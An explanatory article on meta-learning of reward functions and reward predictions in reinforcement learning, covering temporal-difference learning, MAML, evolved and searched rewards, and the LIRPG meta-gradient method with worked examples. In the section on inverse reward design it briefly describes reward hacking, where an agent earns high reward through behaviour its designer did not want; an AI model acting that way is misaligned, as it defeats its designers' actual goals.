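# Meta-learning of reward functions and reward predictions

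## What a reward signal is, and what it means to learn how to learn

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward, a number it receives after each action. A designer usually defines the reward once, with a formula or the score of a game, and the definition stays fixed throughout training. In some methods, a second, slower learning process instead produces the reward or the program's predictions of reward. These methods are a form of meta-learning, or learning to learn, because the slower process changes how the program learns.

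### A corridor with one reward

Picture a robot in a corridor of five cells, lettered A to E from left to right. Every trip starts in the middle cell, C, and at each step the robot moves one cell left or right. Leaving by the right-hand end brings a reward of 1. Every other step, including the one that leaves by the left, brings 0. (The corridor is a small change to a task that Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, use for comparing learning methods. In their version the walker drifts at random and has no choice to make.)

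The program that picks the moves is the agent. Its policy is the rule by which it picks, formally a mapping from each state (here, each cell) to a probability for each action. One trip is an episode, and all the episodes that one agent lives through, from random initialisation to the end of its training, make up its lifetime. The agent tries to maximise the return, which is the sum of all the rewards still to come, with later ones counting for less:

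$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a robot that walks straight out to the right gets its reward on the third step, so its return from C is $0.9^2 = 0.81$. A robot that wavers and gets out on the thirteenth step has a return of about 0.28. With $\gamma = 1$, both would have a return of 1, so a robot would gain nothing by getting out sooner.

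A value function gives, for each state, the return that the agent can expect from there if it follows its policy. For the policy "always go right", the value of C is 0.81. For a policy that flips a coin in every cell, it is about 0.26. The reward function, the rule that assigns a reward to each step, is part of the task and is the same for both policies. The value function depends on the agent's behavior as well as the task. Sutton and Barto call rewards primary and values secondary, because values are predictions of reward. But they add that an agent should choose its actions by value, since a step that brings no immediate reward may lead to reward later.

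### Learning before any reward arrives

The agent doesn't know the true values. It keeps estimates, written $V$, and corrects them as it goes. It could wait for the end of each trip and compare its estimates with the return that it actually got. Temporal-difference learning corrects them after every step instead, by means of the temporal-difference error:

$$\delta_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma V(S_{t+1}) - V(S_t)$$

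Here $S_t$ is the state that the agent has just left and $S_{t+1}$ the one it has entered. Say that the robot, partway through training, has an estimate of 0.5 for C and 0.8 for D. It moves from C to D and receives a reward of 0. The error is

$$\delta = 0 + 0.9 \times 0.8 - 0.5 = 0.22.$$

D looks better than the old estimate for C implied, so the agent raises its estimate for C by a fraction of the error. With a step size of 0.1, the new estimate is 0.522. The agent has learned something even though it has not received a reward. In an actor–critic agent, which learns both a policy and a value function, the same error of 0.22 would also make the policy slightly more likely to go right from C.

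This is learning from predicted reward. From here on, a reward prediction means any estimate of reward still to come, usually a value function. If all the estimates start at zero and the robot walks straight out to the right three times, the first trip changes only the estimate for E, from 0 to 0.1. The second trip raises D to 0.009, and the third raises C to about 0.0008. The estimates spread backwards from the exit, the only place where a reward occurs. Sutton and Barto describe such methods as learning "a guess from a guess", but the guesses ultimately depend on the real reward at the exit. Without that reward of 1, the error at E becomes negative, and over many trips the estimates fall back towards zero.

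Temporal-difference learning updates its guesses using later guesses. For a fixed policy and a table of estimates, it provably converges to the true values if the step size shrinks in the right way. Sutton and Barto compared it with waiting until the end of each episode to update, over 100 runs of a five-cell random walk, and its estimates were consistently closer to the true values. They also note that nobody has proved either method faster in general.

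There is evidence that brains do something similar. Wolfram Schultz's laboratory recorded dopamine neurons in monkeys that pressed a lever for a drop of apple juice, in experiments that Sutton and Barto review. Early on, the neurons fired when the juice came. After training, many fired at the light that announced it, and once the experimenters added another cue one second before the light, the firing moved to that cue. When the juice failed to come, firing fell below baseline at about the time the juice was due. The temporal-difference error behaves the same way, moving to the earliest reliable predictor and going negative when an expected reward is missing. The match is imperfect, because if the juice comes early, the simplest version of the theory predicts a dip at the usual time, but the neurons show none.

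### Why not hand over the true reward

The reward of 1 at the right-hand exit is an extrinsic reward. It defines the task, comes from outside the agent, and does not change with learning. The obvious approach is to train the agent on this reward alone, and with five cells that works.

If the corridor has 999 cells instead, an agent that starts in the middle and moves at random takes 250,000 steps on average to get out, and half the time it leaves by the end without the reward. If its estimates start at zero, it learns nothing until it first reaches the rewarded end, because every temporal-difference error before then is zero. This is the problem of sparse reward. Delay makes learning harder still, because the agent has to work out which of many earlier steps deserve credit for the reward. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025), a dissertation, presents several remedies.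 In some, an expert who already knows the best policy designs rewards for the learner, adapting them to the learner's current policy if necessary. In another, the agent uses meta-learning to design its own rewards while it trains, without an expert.

Adding rewards by hand is risky. In Sutton and Barto's example, a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may learn to capture them even at the cost of losing the game. They prefer that the designer leave the reward alone and put the hint into the initial value estimates. In the corridor, that means starting with estimates that rise from A to E. This is safer because experience will correct a bad initial estimate, while the agent will keep pursuing a bad reward.

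Sometimes the designer cannot write down the true reward. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, mention agents that must satisfy people, and systems that should save energy, raise throughput and cut latency, with no clear way to combine these goals into one number. Even a reward that looks right may work only in the situations the designer had in mind. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose treating a written reward as an observation about what the designer wants, to be interpreted in light of the training environments it was written for. In a new environment, maximising the same reward may produce behaviour the designer did not want. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent gets high reward through such behaviour. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), a formal study of when rewards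 can express goals, separates the designer from the agent and allows the designer to observe more. For example, someone watching the corridor from above might care about scratches on the wall that the robot has no sensor for.

A limited learner adds another difficulty, because it may do better on the designer's goal by pursuing a different one. Sutton and Barto give the example of animals, which cannot directly assess their own evolutionary fitness or the nutritional value of most of what they eat. Evolution has instead given them a liking for certain tastes, which mostly leads them to the food they need. Similarly, if the robot in the long corridor has a battery that lasts 1,000 steps, the true reward is nearly useless to it, but a small reward for every new cell to the right could get it to the exit with half its charge left.

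That last suggestion is the sort of hand-made extra reward that the chess example warns against. Such a reward is dangerous when nobody measures its effect on the real task. A search over candidate rewards can measure this effect by letting the agent learn from each candidate, then scoring the candidate by the extrinsic reward that the trained agent earns. The search is itself a learning process, and the agent's own learning takes place inside it.

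### Two loops and a range of tasks

Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, set out the general form. An ordinary learning algorithm is a function that takes in the data from an agent's episodes and puts out a policy. People usually design that function. In meta-learning it has adjustable parameters $\theta$ of its own, and a second process adjusts them. The inner loop is the fast process, in which an agent learns one task. The outer loop is the slow one: it changes how the inner loop learns, and judges the change by how well the inner loop then does. Training and test tasks come from a task distribution. For the robot this might be a range of corridors of various lengths, half of them with the reward at the right end and half at the left. The outer loop then maximises

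$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, g_K + g_{K+1} + \dots + g_{H-1} \,\right],$$

where $g_k$ is the return of episode number $k$, counting from 0. In words: draw a task from the distribution, let the learning algorithm with parameters $\theta$ work on it for a lifetime of $H$ episodes, add up the returns from episode $K$ onwards, and average over tasks. The number $K$ matters more than it might seem. If the first few episodes don't count, the outer loop can favour agents that spend them exploring boldly. If $K$ is 0, every wasted trip costs something.

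Beck and colleagues point out that meta-learning needs much more data than ordinary learning, because it trains a learning procedure, and that this procedure may work badly on tasks unlike those it was trained on. People still have to design the range of tasks and decide which parts of the algorithm the outer loop may change. The task distribution can also consist of a single task. The outer loop then adjusts how the agent learns while it is still training, and any gain has to appear within the same lifetime.

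The best-known form of meta-learning learns a starting point. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, a method known as MAML, look for initial network weights from which one or a few ordinary gradient steps go a long way on a new task. Write $L_i(\theta)$ for the loss on task $i$ of a network, here the policy, with weights $\theta$. In reinforcement learning this loss is the expected total reward with a minus sign. The inner update adapts the weights to one task:

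$$\theta_i' = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta L_i(\theta)$$

The agent then collects fresh episodes with the adapted weights, and the outer update moves the starting point so as to lower the loss after adaptation, summed over a batch of $n$ tasks:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \beta \sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_\theta L_i(\theta_i')$$

Both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are step sizes. The loss in the second line depends on $\theta_i'$, but the gradient is with respect to $\theta$, so computing this gradient, called a meta-gradient, requires differentiating through the inner update.

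A small example shows how MAML differs from ordinary training. Suppose the corridor has one cell with an exit on either side, and the reward is behind the right exit in half the tasks and the left exit in the other half. The policy has a single weight $\theta$ and goes right with probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, which is 50% at $\theta = 0$ and 95% at $\theta = 3$. Before adaptation, both starting points earn 0.5 on average across tasks. After one exact inner step with $\alpha = 4$, a weight that started at 0 moves to 1 or −1, as the task requires, and the robot picks the correct exit 73% of the time. A weight that started at 3 hardly moves, because the slope there is so shallow, and the robot averages 51%. The two starts therefore score the same under ordinary training on the mixture of tasks, but $\theta = 0$ scores higher under MAML, which measures reward after the inner step.

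Another common form uses a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step. At each step the network receives the current state, the last action and the last reward, and it keeps its memory from one episode to the next. The outer loop trains the weights, which stay fixed within a lifetime, so the agent stores what it learns about its present corridor only in the memory. RL² is the standard example. Beck and colleagues see a trade-off between the two forms. A memory network can learn almost as well as possible within its task distribution, but tends to do badly outside it. MAML's inner loop is still an ordinary learning algorithm, and under the right conditions it can keep learning on an unfamiliar task.

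Researchers studied meta-learning before they applied it to deep networks. *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning*, Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1987 diploma thesis at the Technical University of Munich, argued that a small number of algorithms cannot capture the essence of learning, and that a learner needs many strategies that suit the context and draw on what it already knows. Finn and colleagues cite the thesis for the general problem of meta-learning, together with Sebastian Thrun and Lorien Pratt's 1998 volume *Learning to Learn*.

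### What the outer loop can produce

MAML as described does not learn a reward, so the agent needs the extrinsic reward of every new task to adapt to it. But an outer loop can also learn other parts of the learner. In the temporal-difference error, for example, it could learn the reward $R$, the prediction $V$, or a replacement for the formula itself.

A learned reward function replaces $R$ or adds to it. It is a function $r_\eta(s, a)$ of state and action whose parameters $\eta$ the outer loop sets, and much of the literature calls it an intrinsic reward. In the long corridor, it might come to give a small reward for each step to the right. The outer loop uses the fixed extrinsic reward to evaluate $\eta$. In the method of Zheng and colleagues, the inner loop uses it too, because the policy learns from the sum of extrinsic and learned reward, while $\eta$ is trained on the extrinsic reward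 only. An agent could instead learn from $r_\eta$ alone, and would then need no extrinsic reward once the outer loop had finished.

Such an outer loop helps when rewards are sparse or delayed and when the learner is limited, but it does not correct a wrongly specified extrinsic reward. If the score leaves out scratches on the walls, the search does not select for a learned reward that prevents them.

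Reward predictions take the place of $V$. Any temporal-difference learner already forms them in its inner loop, but an outer loop can add a better starting estimate, a memory that turns recent experience into predictions, or a better update rule, which is the formula the agent uses to change its policy and predictions after experience. People wrote the rule "add 0.1 times $\delta$", but a network could produce the updates instead, and could even determine what the agent predicts. In these methods, the extrinsic reward usually enters both loops, because the agent observes it during its lifetime and the outer loop uses it for scoring.

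A reward model also goes in the place of $R$. It is easy to confuse with a value function, since each is typically a network that takes in a situation and outputs a number. A reward model outputs the reward for the behaviour it is given, while a value function predicts all the reward still to come. Unlike the other learned rewards, a reward model learns to give rewards that fit human demonstrations, or human judgements about which of two trips through the corridor was better. This data takes the place of the fixed extrinsic reward, which nobody has written down. In the meta-learning version, the inner loop fits the model to a few examples from a new person or task, and the outer loop evaluates how well the fitted model predicts other examples from the same source. An agent can then train on the model's output as on any other reward.

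A few examples are consistent with many reward functions. Sutton and Barto observe that even an expert's complete policy does not determine the expert's reward, because many reward functions make the same policy optimal. For example, a reward that is equal everywhere makes every policy optimal. The outer loop can narrow the choice by using what it learned from earlier people and tasks, which helps to the extent that the new ones resemble them.

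## Reward functions found by evolution and exhaustive search

The first experiments in this line used simulated natural selection as the outer loop. In *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, Ackley and Littman (1992) asked whether creatures could learn if natural selection were the only feedback. Their simulated creatures lived in an artificial world and received no reward or score. Selection depended only on whether a creature lived long enough to reproduce.

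Their description leaves out the code, the learning rates and many other settings. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) rebuilt the world in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* and chose those settings themselves. Their version is a grid of 100 by 100 cells with plants to eat, trees to hide in, walls, and carnivores that hunt the creatures. A creature can hold up to 100 units of energy and uses 0.3 on every move. It dies when its energy or its health reaches zero. It can reproduce when it has more than 60 units, and doing so uses 50.

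Each creature has two small neural networks that receive the same 28 numbers, most of them about what lies nearby in each direction. The action network picks the moves, and learning changes its inherited weights. The evaluation network outputs a single number rating the present situation, and its inherited weights stay fixed for life. If a move takes the creature towards a plant and the evaluation rises from 0.4 to 0.6, the action network becomes more likely to repeat that move. If the evaluation falls, the move becomes less likely.

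This rise or fall is the temporal-difference error with the reward set to 0 and the discount set to 1. The evaluation network therefore works more like an inherited value function than a reward function. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) make the same distinction in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* when they compare the network with their own work. Only selection changes the evaluation network, so it does not sink to zero when no reward arrives, as an ordinary value function would. The designer fixes the physics of the world and the rules of birth and death, evolution supplies the evaluation, and a creature needs no external reward during its life.

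### Survival with and without learning

Ackley and Littman found that learning and evolution together were better than either alone at producing populations that survived to the end of the simulation. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo measured the differences over 4,000 trials per condition and stopped each trial at 2,000 steps if any creatures were still alive.

| Condition | Mean survival of the population (steps) | Trials that reached step 2,000 |
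|---|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 | 479 |
| Learning only | 1,015 | 347 |
| Random weights, no learning or evolution | 905 | 133 |
| Random walk | 864 | 132 |
| Evolution only | 837 | 92 |

The combination of evolution and learning again does best, but it beats learning alone by only 61 steps, and evolution without learning does worse than random wandering. The 2,000-step limit probably explains much of this, since it leaves time for few generations. Ackley and Littman described effects that appeared after more than three million steps.

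The form of the learner mattered more than evolution did. When Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo replaced both networks with short lists of graded if–then rules, mean survival rose to 1,277 steps for creatures that both learned and evolved. Even without evolution, creatures with rule lists survived 74 steps longer than those with evolved networks.

Two of the long-run effects affect whether an inherited evaluation stays useful. In the Baldwin effect, behaviour that each generation must at first learn, such as approaching plants, gradually becomes innate. In the shielding effect, those innate habits become good enough to protect a creature from its bad evaluation network. A mutation that makes the network assign high value to the wrong things then does the creature little harm, so selection no longer removes it, and the evolved evaluation can decay even while the population is doing well.

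Later researchers have kept the births and deaths but evolved an actual reward function. In *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024), each agent inherits a reward function from its parent and uses it for reinforcement learning. The agent's age and energy determine when it reproduces or dies, and no central procedure ranks the agents.

### The optimal reward problem

Singh and colleagues took the opposite route and made the ranking explicit. They start with an agent $A$, a set $\mathcal{R}$ of candidate reward functions, a distribution $P$ over environments and a fitness function $F$, which assigns a number to everything that happens in one lifetime. The optimal reward function is the candidate whose learner achieves the highest fitness on average. In Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, a longer paper from 2010, the definition reads

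$$r^* = \arg\max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}_{E \sim P}\; \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle A(r),\, E\rangle}\,[F(h)].$$

Here $E$ is an environment drawn from $P$, and $h$ is the history of one lifetime in which the agent learns from $r$.

Fitness $F$ serves as the extrinsic reward here, but only the outer loop uses it; the agent maximises $r$. Somebody still has to write $F$. In *The Reward Problem*, a workshop paper on the origin of reward signals, Mathewson (2024) asks where the fitness function comes from for evolved rewards in general.

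One candidate reward is based on fitness and gives a positive number whenever fitness increases and a lower number otherwise. If $\mathcal{R}$ contains this fitness-based reward, the best reward in $\mathcal{R}$ can't do worse, because the search could always return the fitness-based one. Singh and colleagues wanted to know whether another reward in $\mathcal{R}$ would do better.

### Hunger and thirst

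The first experiment uses a 6 by 6 grid divided into four rooms by walls with gaps. One corner always has food and another always has water. These corners vary between environments but stay the same throughout the agent's lifetime of 75,000 steps. When the agent eats, it is not hungry for one step, and each such step adds 1 to its fitness. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but the agent cannot eat while thirsty, and after it drinks, thirst returns with probability 0.1 at each step.

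The agent uses Q-learning, a temporal-difference method that keeps an estimate of the return for every action in every state and mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. A candidate reward consists of four numbers between −1 and 1, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 candidates. The winner gives −0.05 when the agent is hungry and thirsty, and −0.01 when it is hungry but not thirsty. When it is not hungry, it receives 1.0 if thirsty and 0.5 if not. (The last two numbers look as if they are the wrong way round, but the agent is so rarely in either state that Singh and colleagues leave them out of their analysis.)

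The gap of 0.04 between the first two numbers is a penalty for thirst, which does not count toward fitness. Every candidate that beat the best fitness-based reward had such a penalty, and performance was highest when the penalty was 0.04. Some candidates made the absence of thirst so rewarding that the agent drank a great deal and seldom ate.

If only eating brings reward, the agent has to drink, cross the grid and eat several times before its value estimate for drinking rises. With the penalty, drinking increases the agent's reward on the next step. The search could build the benefit of drinking into the reward function because drinking helps the agent eat in every environment. The location of the water differs between environments, so each agent has to learn it during its lifetime and store it in its value estimates.

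The small negative rewards also push the agent to explore. All estimates start near zero, so an action the agent has tried while hungry soon looks worse than one it hasn't tried, and it tries the other. Rewards that were positive when the agent was not hungry and exactly zero otherwise did very poorly. Singh and colleagues suspect this was because they lacked that push to explore.

### Boxes

In the second experiment, the same grid has a box in each of two corners, which makes six possible layouts. A closed box contains food. When the agent opens it, the box is half-open for one step, and the food escapes unless the agent eats it in that step. An open box closes with probability 0.1 per step. Each meal adds 1 to fitness. The search covered 54,000 candidate reward functions, which can depend on hunger and on the state of both boxes, but not on the agent's location.

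There were two conditions. In the constant condition, a lifetime lasted 10,000 steps and food was available throughout. In the step condition it lasted 20,000, and the boxes stayed empty for the first half, so no agent could gain any fitness until then. Singh and colleagues give these rewards for the best candidate and the best fitness-based one:

| State | Constant: best | Constant: fitness-based | Step: best | Step: fitness-based |
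|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just ate, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Just ate, one open, one closed | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, one half-open, one open | 0.2 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one half-open, one closed | 0.1 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both open | −0.01 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one open, one closed | −0.05 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both closed | −0.02 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

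Both winning reward functions favor opening a box, even if the agent gets nothing to eat. In the constant condition, opening a box brings a positive reward. In the step condition, it brings a smaller penalty than the agent receives in any other hungry state. An agent with the step-condition reward therefore spends the first half of its life, when there is no food, running between boxes and opening them. When food appears at step 10,000, it already knows the route and eats at a nearly constant rate from then on. An agent with the fitness-based reward only then begins to learn that boxes contain food.

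The best reward functions also give higher reward when both boxes are open, which leads the agent to eat from each in turn. A box takes ten steps on average to close, and walking to the other box takes fewer, so alternating is better than waiting. The fitness-based agent mostly waits at one box until it closes. As with thirst, the rewards must be balanced carefully. Under some candidates, agents kept both boxes open even more often but didn't stop to eat.

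Sutton and Barto's advice to put hints into the initial value estimates, not the reward, would not work well in the step condition. The agent would open boxes at first, find nothing, and correct its estimates, so the hint could disappear long before the food came. A reward for opening boxes would remain throughout the agent's lifetime. Singh and colleagues still consider the advice sound for designers who adjust rewards by intuition, but they found their own rewards through a search that measured the fitness each candidate produced.

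People had prepared that search carefully, though. They chose the features that a reward could depend on, picked the candidate values after some experience with these environments, and set the closing probability so that running between the boxes would be worthwhile. The experiments show that rewards better than fitness exist and that a search can find them in a well-chosen set, but they are weaker evidence that a search would succeed with a set that nobody had tailored to the problem.

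### Why only a limited agent gains

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, argue that a reward other than the designer's goal helps only because the agent is limited. An agent that could find and follow the best possible way of choosing actions from past experience, judged by the designer's goal, would gain nothing from another reward. A real agent can reach only some ways of choosing actions, because it plans only a few steps ahead, has a poor memory or learns slowly. If it pursues the designer's goal directly, it may miss the best one within its reach, and a different reward may lead it there. The designer can therefore tune the reward like any other setting of the agent, such as the step size.

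Sorg and colleagues present the claim about unlimited agents as a conjecture and test it with an agent whose limit they can adjust. The agent is a bird on a 3-by-3 grid with three dead-end corridors that join at the left. A worm sits at the end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible. The bird sees everything, including the worm, and learns a model of how its actions change the world, but uses it to plan only $d$ steps ahead. From the worst position, it needs to look 8 steps ahead to see the reward for eating.

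If $d$ is 3 and the worm is 6 steps away, every action looks equally good and the bird moves at random. So the candidate rewards add a second term to the designer's own:

$$r(s,a) = \beta_E\,\phi_E(s) + \beta_c\left(1 - \frac{1}{c(s,a)}\right)$$

Here $\phi_E$ is 1 when the bird has just eaten and 0 otherwise, and $c(s,a)$ is the number of steps since the bird last took action $a$ in state $s$. The second term is 0 for an action last taken one step ago and 0.9 for one last taken ten steps ago. With a positive $\beta_c$, the bird works its way through the corridors instead of dithering.

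For each planning depth from 0 to 9, Sorg and colleagues searched for the best pair of coefficients and compared the resulting reward with the designer's. At depth 0 the bird doesn't plan, so both rewards produced random behaviour. At depths of 8 and above, the designer's reward was already optimal. In between, the extra term helped a great deal. At some depths, a bird with the better reward did at least as well as one that looked two steps further ahead with the designer's reward. These results fit the argument's prediction, although they come from one small world.

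A second test limits the bird's memory instead of its planning. The bird can plan any number of steps ahead, but it sees the worm only when they are in the same cell, and its model does not account for which corridors it has just checked. With the designer's reward, it ate about 0.009 worms per 1,000 steps, compared with 6 for a bird moving at random. It got stuck because its model kept predicting food where it had eaten before. With the best reward from the search, which put nearly all its weight on the second term, it ate 74.5. But a bird that kept track of where the worm could be ate 115 with no extra reward, so when the designer can remove the limit, doing so may be better than changing the reward.

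Since these rewards compensate for particular weaknesses, they may carry over to another world that exposes the same weakness. Sorg and colleagues tested this with a bird in two worlds, each with one part that the bird's model got wrong. One had a dark room where the bird couldn't tell two cells apart, and the other had a cell where a fan blew it away from the worm. The best rewards penalised situations that the model predicted badly and gave a small bonus for actions that the bird had rarely tried. The reward from the windy world worked just as well in the dark one, at about 90 worms per 1,000 steps, compared with 14 for the designer's reward. The reward from the dark world achieved 78 in the windy one, compared with 34 for the designer's reward.

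In practice, almost every agent is limited in this way. The Q-learner in the boxes world would eventually learn the best policy from a fitness-based reward if it lived long enough and the environment stayed the same. But fitness depends on the agent's whole lifetime, so how fast it learns matters more than the policy it would eventually reach.

### Evolved rewards in capture the flag

The same two loops also work with large neural networks. Max Jaderberg and colleagues at DeepMind described the best-known case in *Science* in 2019. Their agents learned to play capture the flag, in which each team tries to carry the other's flag back to its own base, in a version of the video game Quake III Arena. The agents saw only pixels. The extrinsic reward was the match result, which came minutes after most of the actions that decided it.

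Each agent learned from its own internal reward, which assigned values to game events such as picking up the flag or tagging an opponent. Thirty agents trained together, as teammates and as opponents. From time to time, a weaker agent copied the network weights and reward values of a stronger one, with small random changes to the reward values. The outer loop chose which agents to copy by whether they won matches, while the inner loop trained each agent on its internal reward. The trained agents won most of their matches against strong human players. They also had a memory that worked at two speeds and trained with varied partners and opponents, so the win rate alone doesn't measure how much the evolved rewards contributed.

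### What a search costs

To judge one candidate reward in the boxes world, Singh and colleagues had to simulate whole lifetimes of learning, and they report averages over 200 environments. For 54,000 candidates and lifetimes of 10,000 steps, that comes to 108 billion steps, and they repeated the evaluation for several combinations of learning rate and exploration rate. Each candidate consisted of seven numbers. With ten possible values for each number, there would have been 10 million candidates, and every additional number would multiply that by ten. Singh and colleagues say that finding the true optimum is usually intractable, so they settle for a good candidate.

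Evolution can need fewer trials than exhaustive search because it concentrates on variants of candidates that have already worked. The capture-the-flag agents saved more computation by changing their rewards during training instead of starting a new lifetime for each candidate. In some recent methods, language models write the candidates. But a fitness score alone measures only how well a candidate did, not which way to change each of its parameters.

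Barto (2010), in a technical report from the University of Massachusetts, computed the gradient of an agent's fitness with respect to its reward function, which gives the direction in which to change the reward. He computed it from the record of the agent's experience and updated the reward after each such record. In tests that included the hunger-and-thirst and boxes worlds, this method started from random rewards and found high-performing ones. Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, attribute the simplicity of earlier learned rewards, which expressed little more than a preference for certain objects, to exhaustive search. They wanted a recurrent network to compute the reward from the agent's whole history. Such a network has far too many parameters to search exhaustively, but a gradient can adjust them all at once.

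## Adjusting the reward by gradient while the agent trains

The most practical of the early gradient methods changed only the reward of an agent that plans by searching ahead. In 2018 Zheng and colleagues used gradients to adjust the reward of an agent whose policy also changes as it learns. Their algorithm, LIRPG (Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient), runs two loops in a single training run on one task. The inner loop trains the policy on the sum of the extrinsic reward and a learned intrinsic reward. The outer loop trains the intrinsic reward, a neural network, on the extrinsic reward alone, which is the only part of the reward that the designer fixes. The agent needs the extrinsic reward throughout training because the outer loop keeps using it.

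### The meta-gradient, one step at a time

A policy-gradient method changes the policy's weights $\theta$ so that actions become more likely if a high return followed them. For an action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, LIRPG's inner update is

$$\theta' = \theta + \alpha\, G^{ex+in}_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t).$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability of taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and the gradient of its logarithm is the direction to move the weights $\theta$ to make that action more likely. The step size is $\alpha$. The return $G^{ex+in}_t$ is computed from the extrinsic reward plus $\lambda$ times the learned reward $r_\eta$, where $\eta$ are the weights of the reward network.

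Now write $J^{ex}(\theta')$ for the extrinsic return that the updated policy can expect. The learned reward isn't part of that return, so $\eta$ can affect it only by changing $\theta'$. The chain rule therefore splits the meta-gradient into two factors:

$$\nabla_\eta J^{ex} = \nabla_{\theta'} J^{ex} \;\nabla_\eta \theta'.$$

The factor $\nabla_\eta \theta'$ measures how far a small change in the reward would have moved the policy. In the inner update, neither the old weights nor the extrinsic rewards depend on $\eta$, so both drop out and only the learned reward remains:

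$$\nabla_\eta \theta' = \alpha\lambda \sum_{i \ge t} \gamma^{\,i-t}\, \nabla_\eta r_\eta(s_i, a_i)\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t).$$

The factor $\nabla_{\theta'} J^{ex}$ is an ordinary policy gradient for the extrinsic reward alone, taken at the updated weights. Strictly, it needs a new episode played with the updated policy. To save data, Zheng and colleagues reuse the old episode and correct for the mismatch by dividing by the probability that the old policy gave to the action:

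$$\nabla_{\theta'} J^{ex} \approx G^{ex}_t\, \frac{\nabla_{\theta'} \pi_{\theta'}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

The algorithm multiplies the two factors, moves $\eta$ a small step in the resulting direction, and repeats with a new episode. The learned reward for a behaviour goes up if more of that behaviour would have raised the extrinsic return.

### The same calculation for two arms

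A two-armed bandit is a task with one choice and no states. Suppose arm A gives an extrinsic reward of 1 and arm B gives 0. As in the one-cell corridor, the policy has a single weight $\theta$ and picks A with probability $\sigma(\theta) = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. The step size and $\lambda$ are both 1, and $\theta$ and the learned rewards $\eta_A$ and $\eta_B$ all start at 0.

The numbers are simplest if the policy trains on the learned reward alone, a variant that Zheng and colleagues also tested. The expected learned reward is $\sigma(\theta)\,\eta_A + (1-\sigma(\theta))\,\eta_B$, and its slope in $\theta$ is $\sigma(\theta)(1-\sigma(\theta))(\eta_A - \eta_B)$. At $\theta = 0$ the first part of that slope is $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$, so the inner update gives

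$$\theta' = 0 + 0.25\,(\eta_A - \eta_B) = 0, \qquad \frac{\partial \theta'}{\partial \eta_A} = 0.25.$$

The policy hasn't moved, because both learned rewards are zero, but the derivative gives its response if $\eta_A$ were larger. The expected extrinsic return is simply the probability of picking A, $\sigma(\theta')$, and its slope at $\theta' = 0$ is again 0.25. The meta-gradient on A's learned reward is the product:

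$$\frac{\partial J^{ex}}{\partial \eta_A} = 0.25 \times 0.25 = 0.0625.$$

For B it is −0.0625. After an outer step of size 1, the learned rewards are 0.0625 for A and −0.0625 for B, and the policy begins to favour A without training on the extrinsic reward.

In standard LIRPG the policy also learns from the extrinsic reward, so the first update gives $\theta' = 0.25$. The slope of the extrinsic return is slightly lower there, at 0.2461, so the meta-gradient is $0.2461 \times 0.25 = 0.0615$. After the next policy update the agent picks A 62.9% of the time, compared with 62.2% without the learned reward. The gain is small because the extrinsic reward in this task already arrives immediately after every choice.

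### Atari games and simulated bodies

Zheng and colleagues tested LIRPG on 15 Atari games, where the extrinsic reward was the change in the game's score. The baseline was A2C, a standard actor–critic agent. The LIRPG agent was the same A2C agent with an added reward network. This network took the last four screen images as input and output a number between −1 and 1 for each possible action. Each agent played 50 million steps per game, in five separate runs.

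The LIRPG agent did better than A2C in all 15 games, by over 10% in nine of them on a scale normalised by human scores. It also beat a stronger baseline in 13 games. That baseline received a small constant bonus for every step it stayed alive, which suits shooting games. But the comparison somewhat favours LIRPG, because Zheng and colleagues tried six values of $\lambda$ and four of another setting and plotted the best results, while they kept plain A2C at its default settings and tuned the size of the survival bonus on only two games.

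The other tests used MuJoCo, a physics simulator, with five simulated bodies that learn to move: Hopper, HalfCheetah, Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid. The baseline was PPO, a policy-gradient method that limits how far the policy can move in each update. To make the task harder, the experimenters gave the agent the accumulated extrinsic reward only every 10, 20 or 40 steps. The learned reward was still available at every step. With a 20-step delay, LIRPG clearly improved on PPO for four of the five bodies and did worse on Ant, averaged over ten runs of a million steps. The experimenters show these gains as learning curves and give no percentages. This time they used the same settings for every body, so the result doesn't depend on picking the best of many settings.

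They also trained the policy on the learned reward alone. It did about as well as with both rewards on three bodies, worse on Hopper and better on HalfCheetah. A survival bonus alone could not have produced these results, since it gives the agent no reason to move forward. So the reward network had learned a good deal about the task, although it was still trained on the extrinsic reward throughout.

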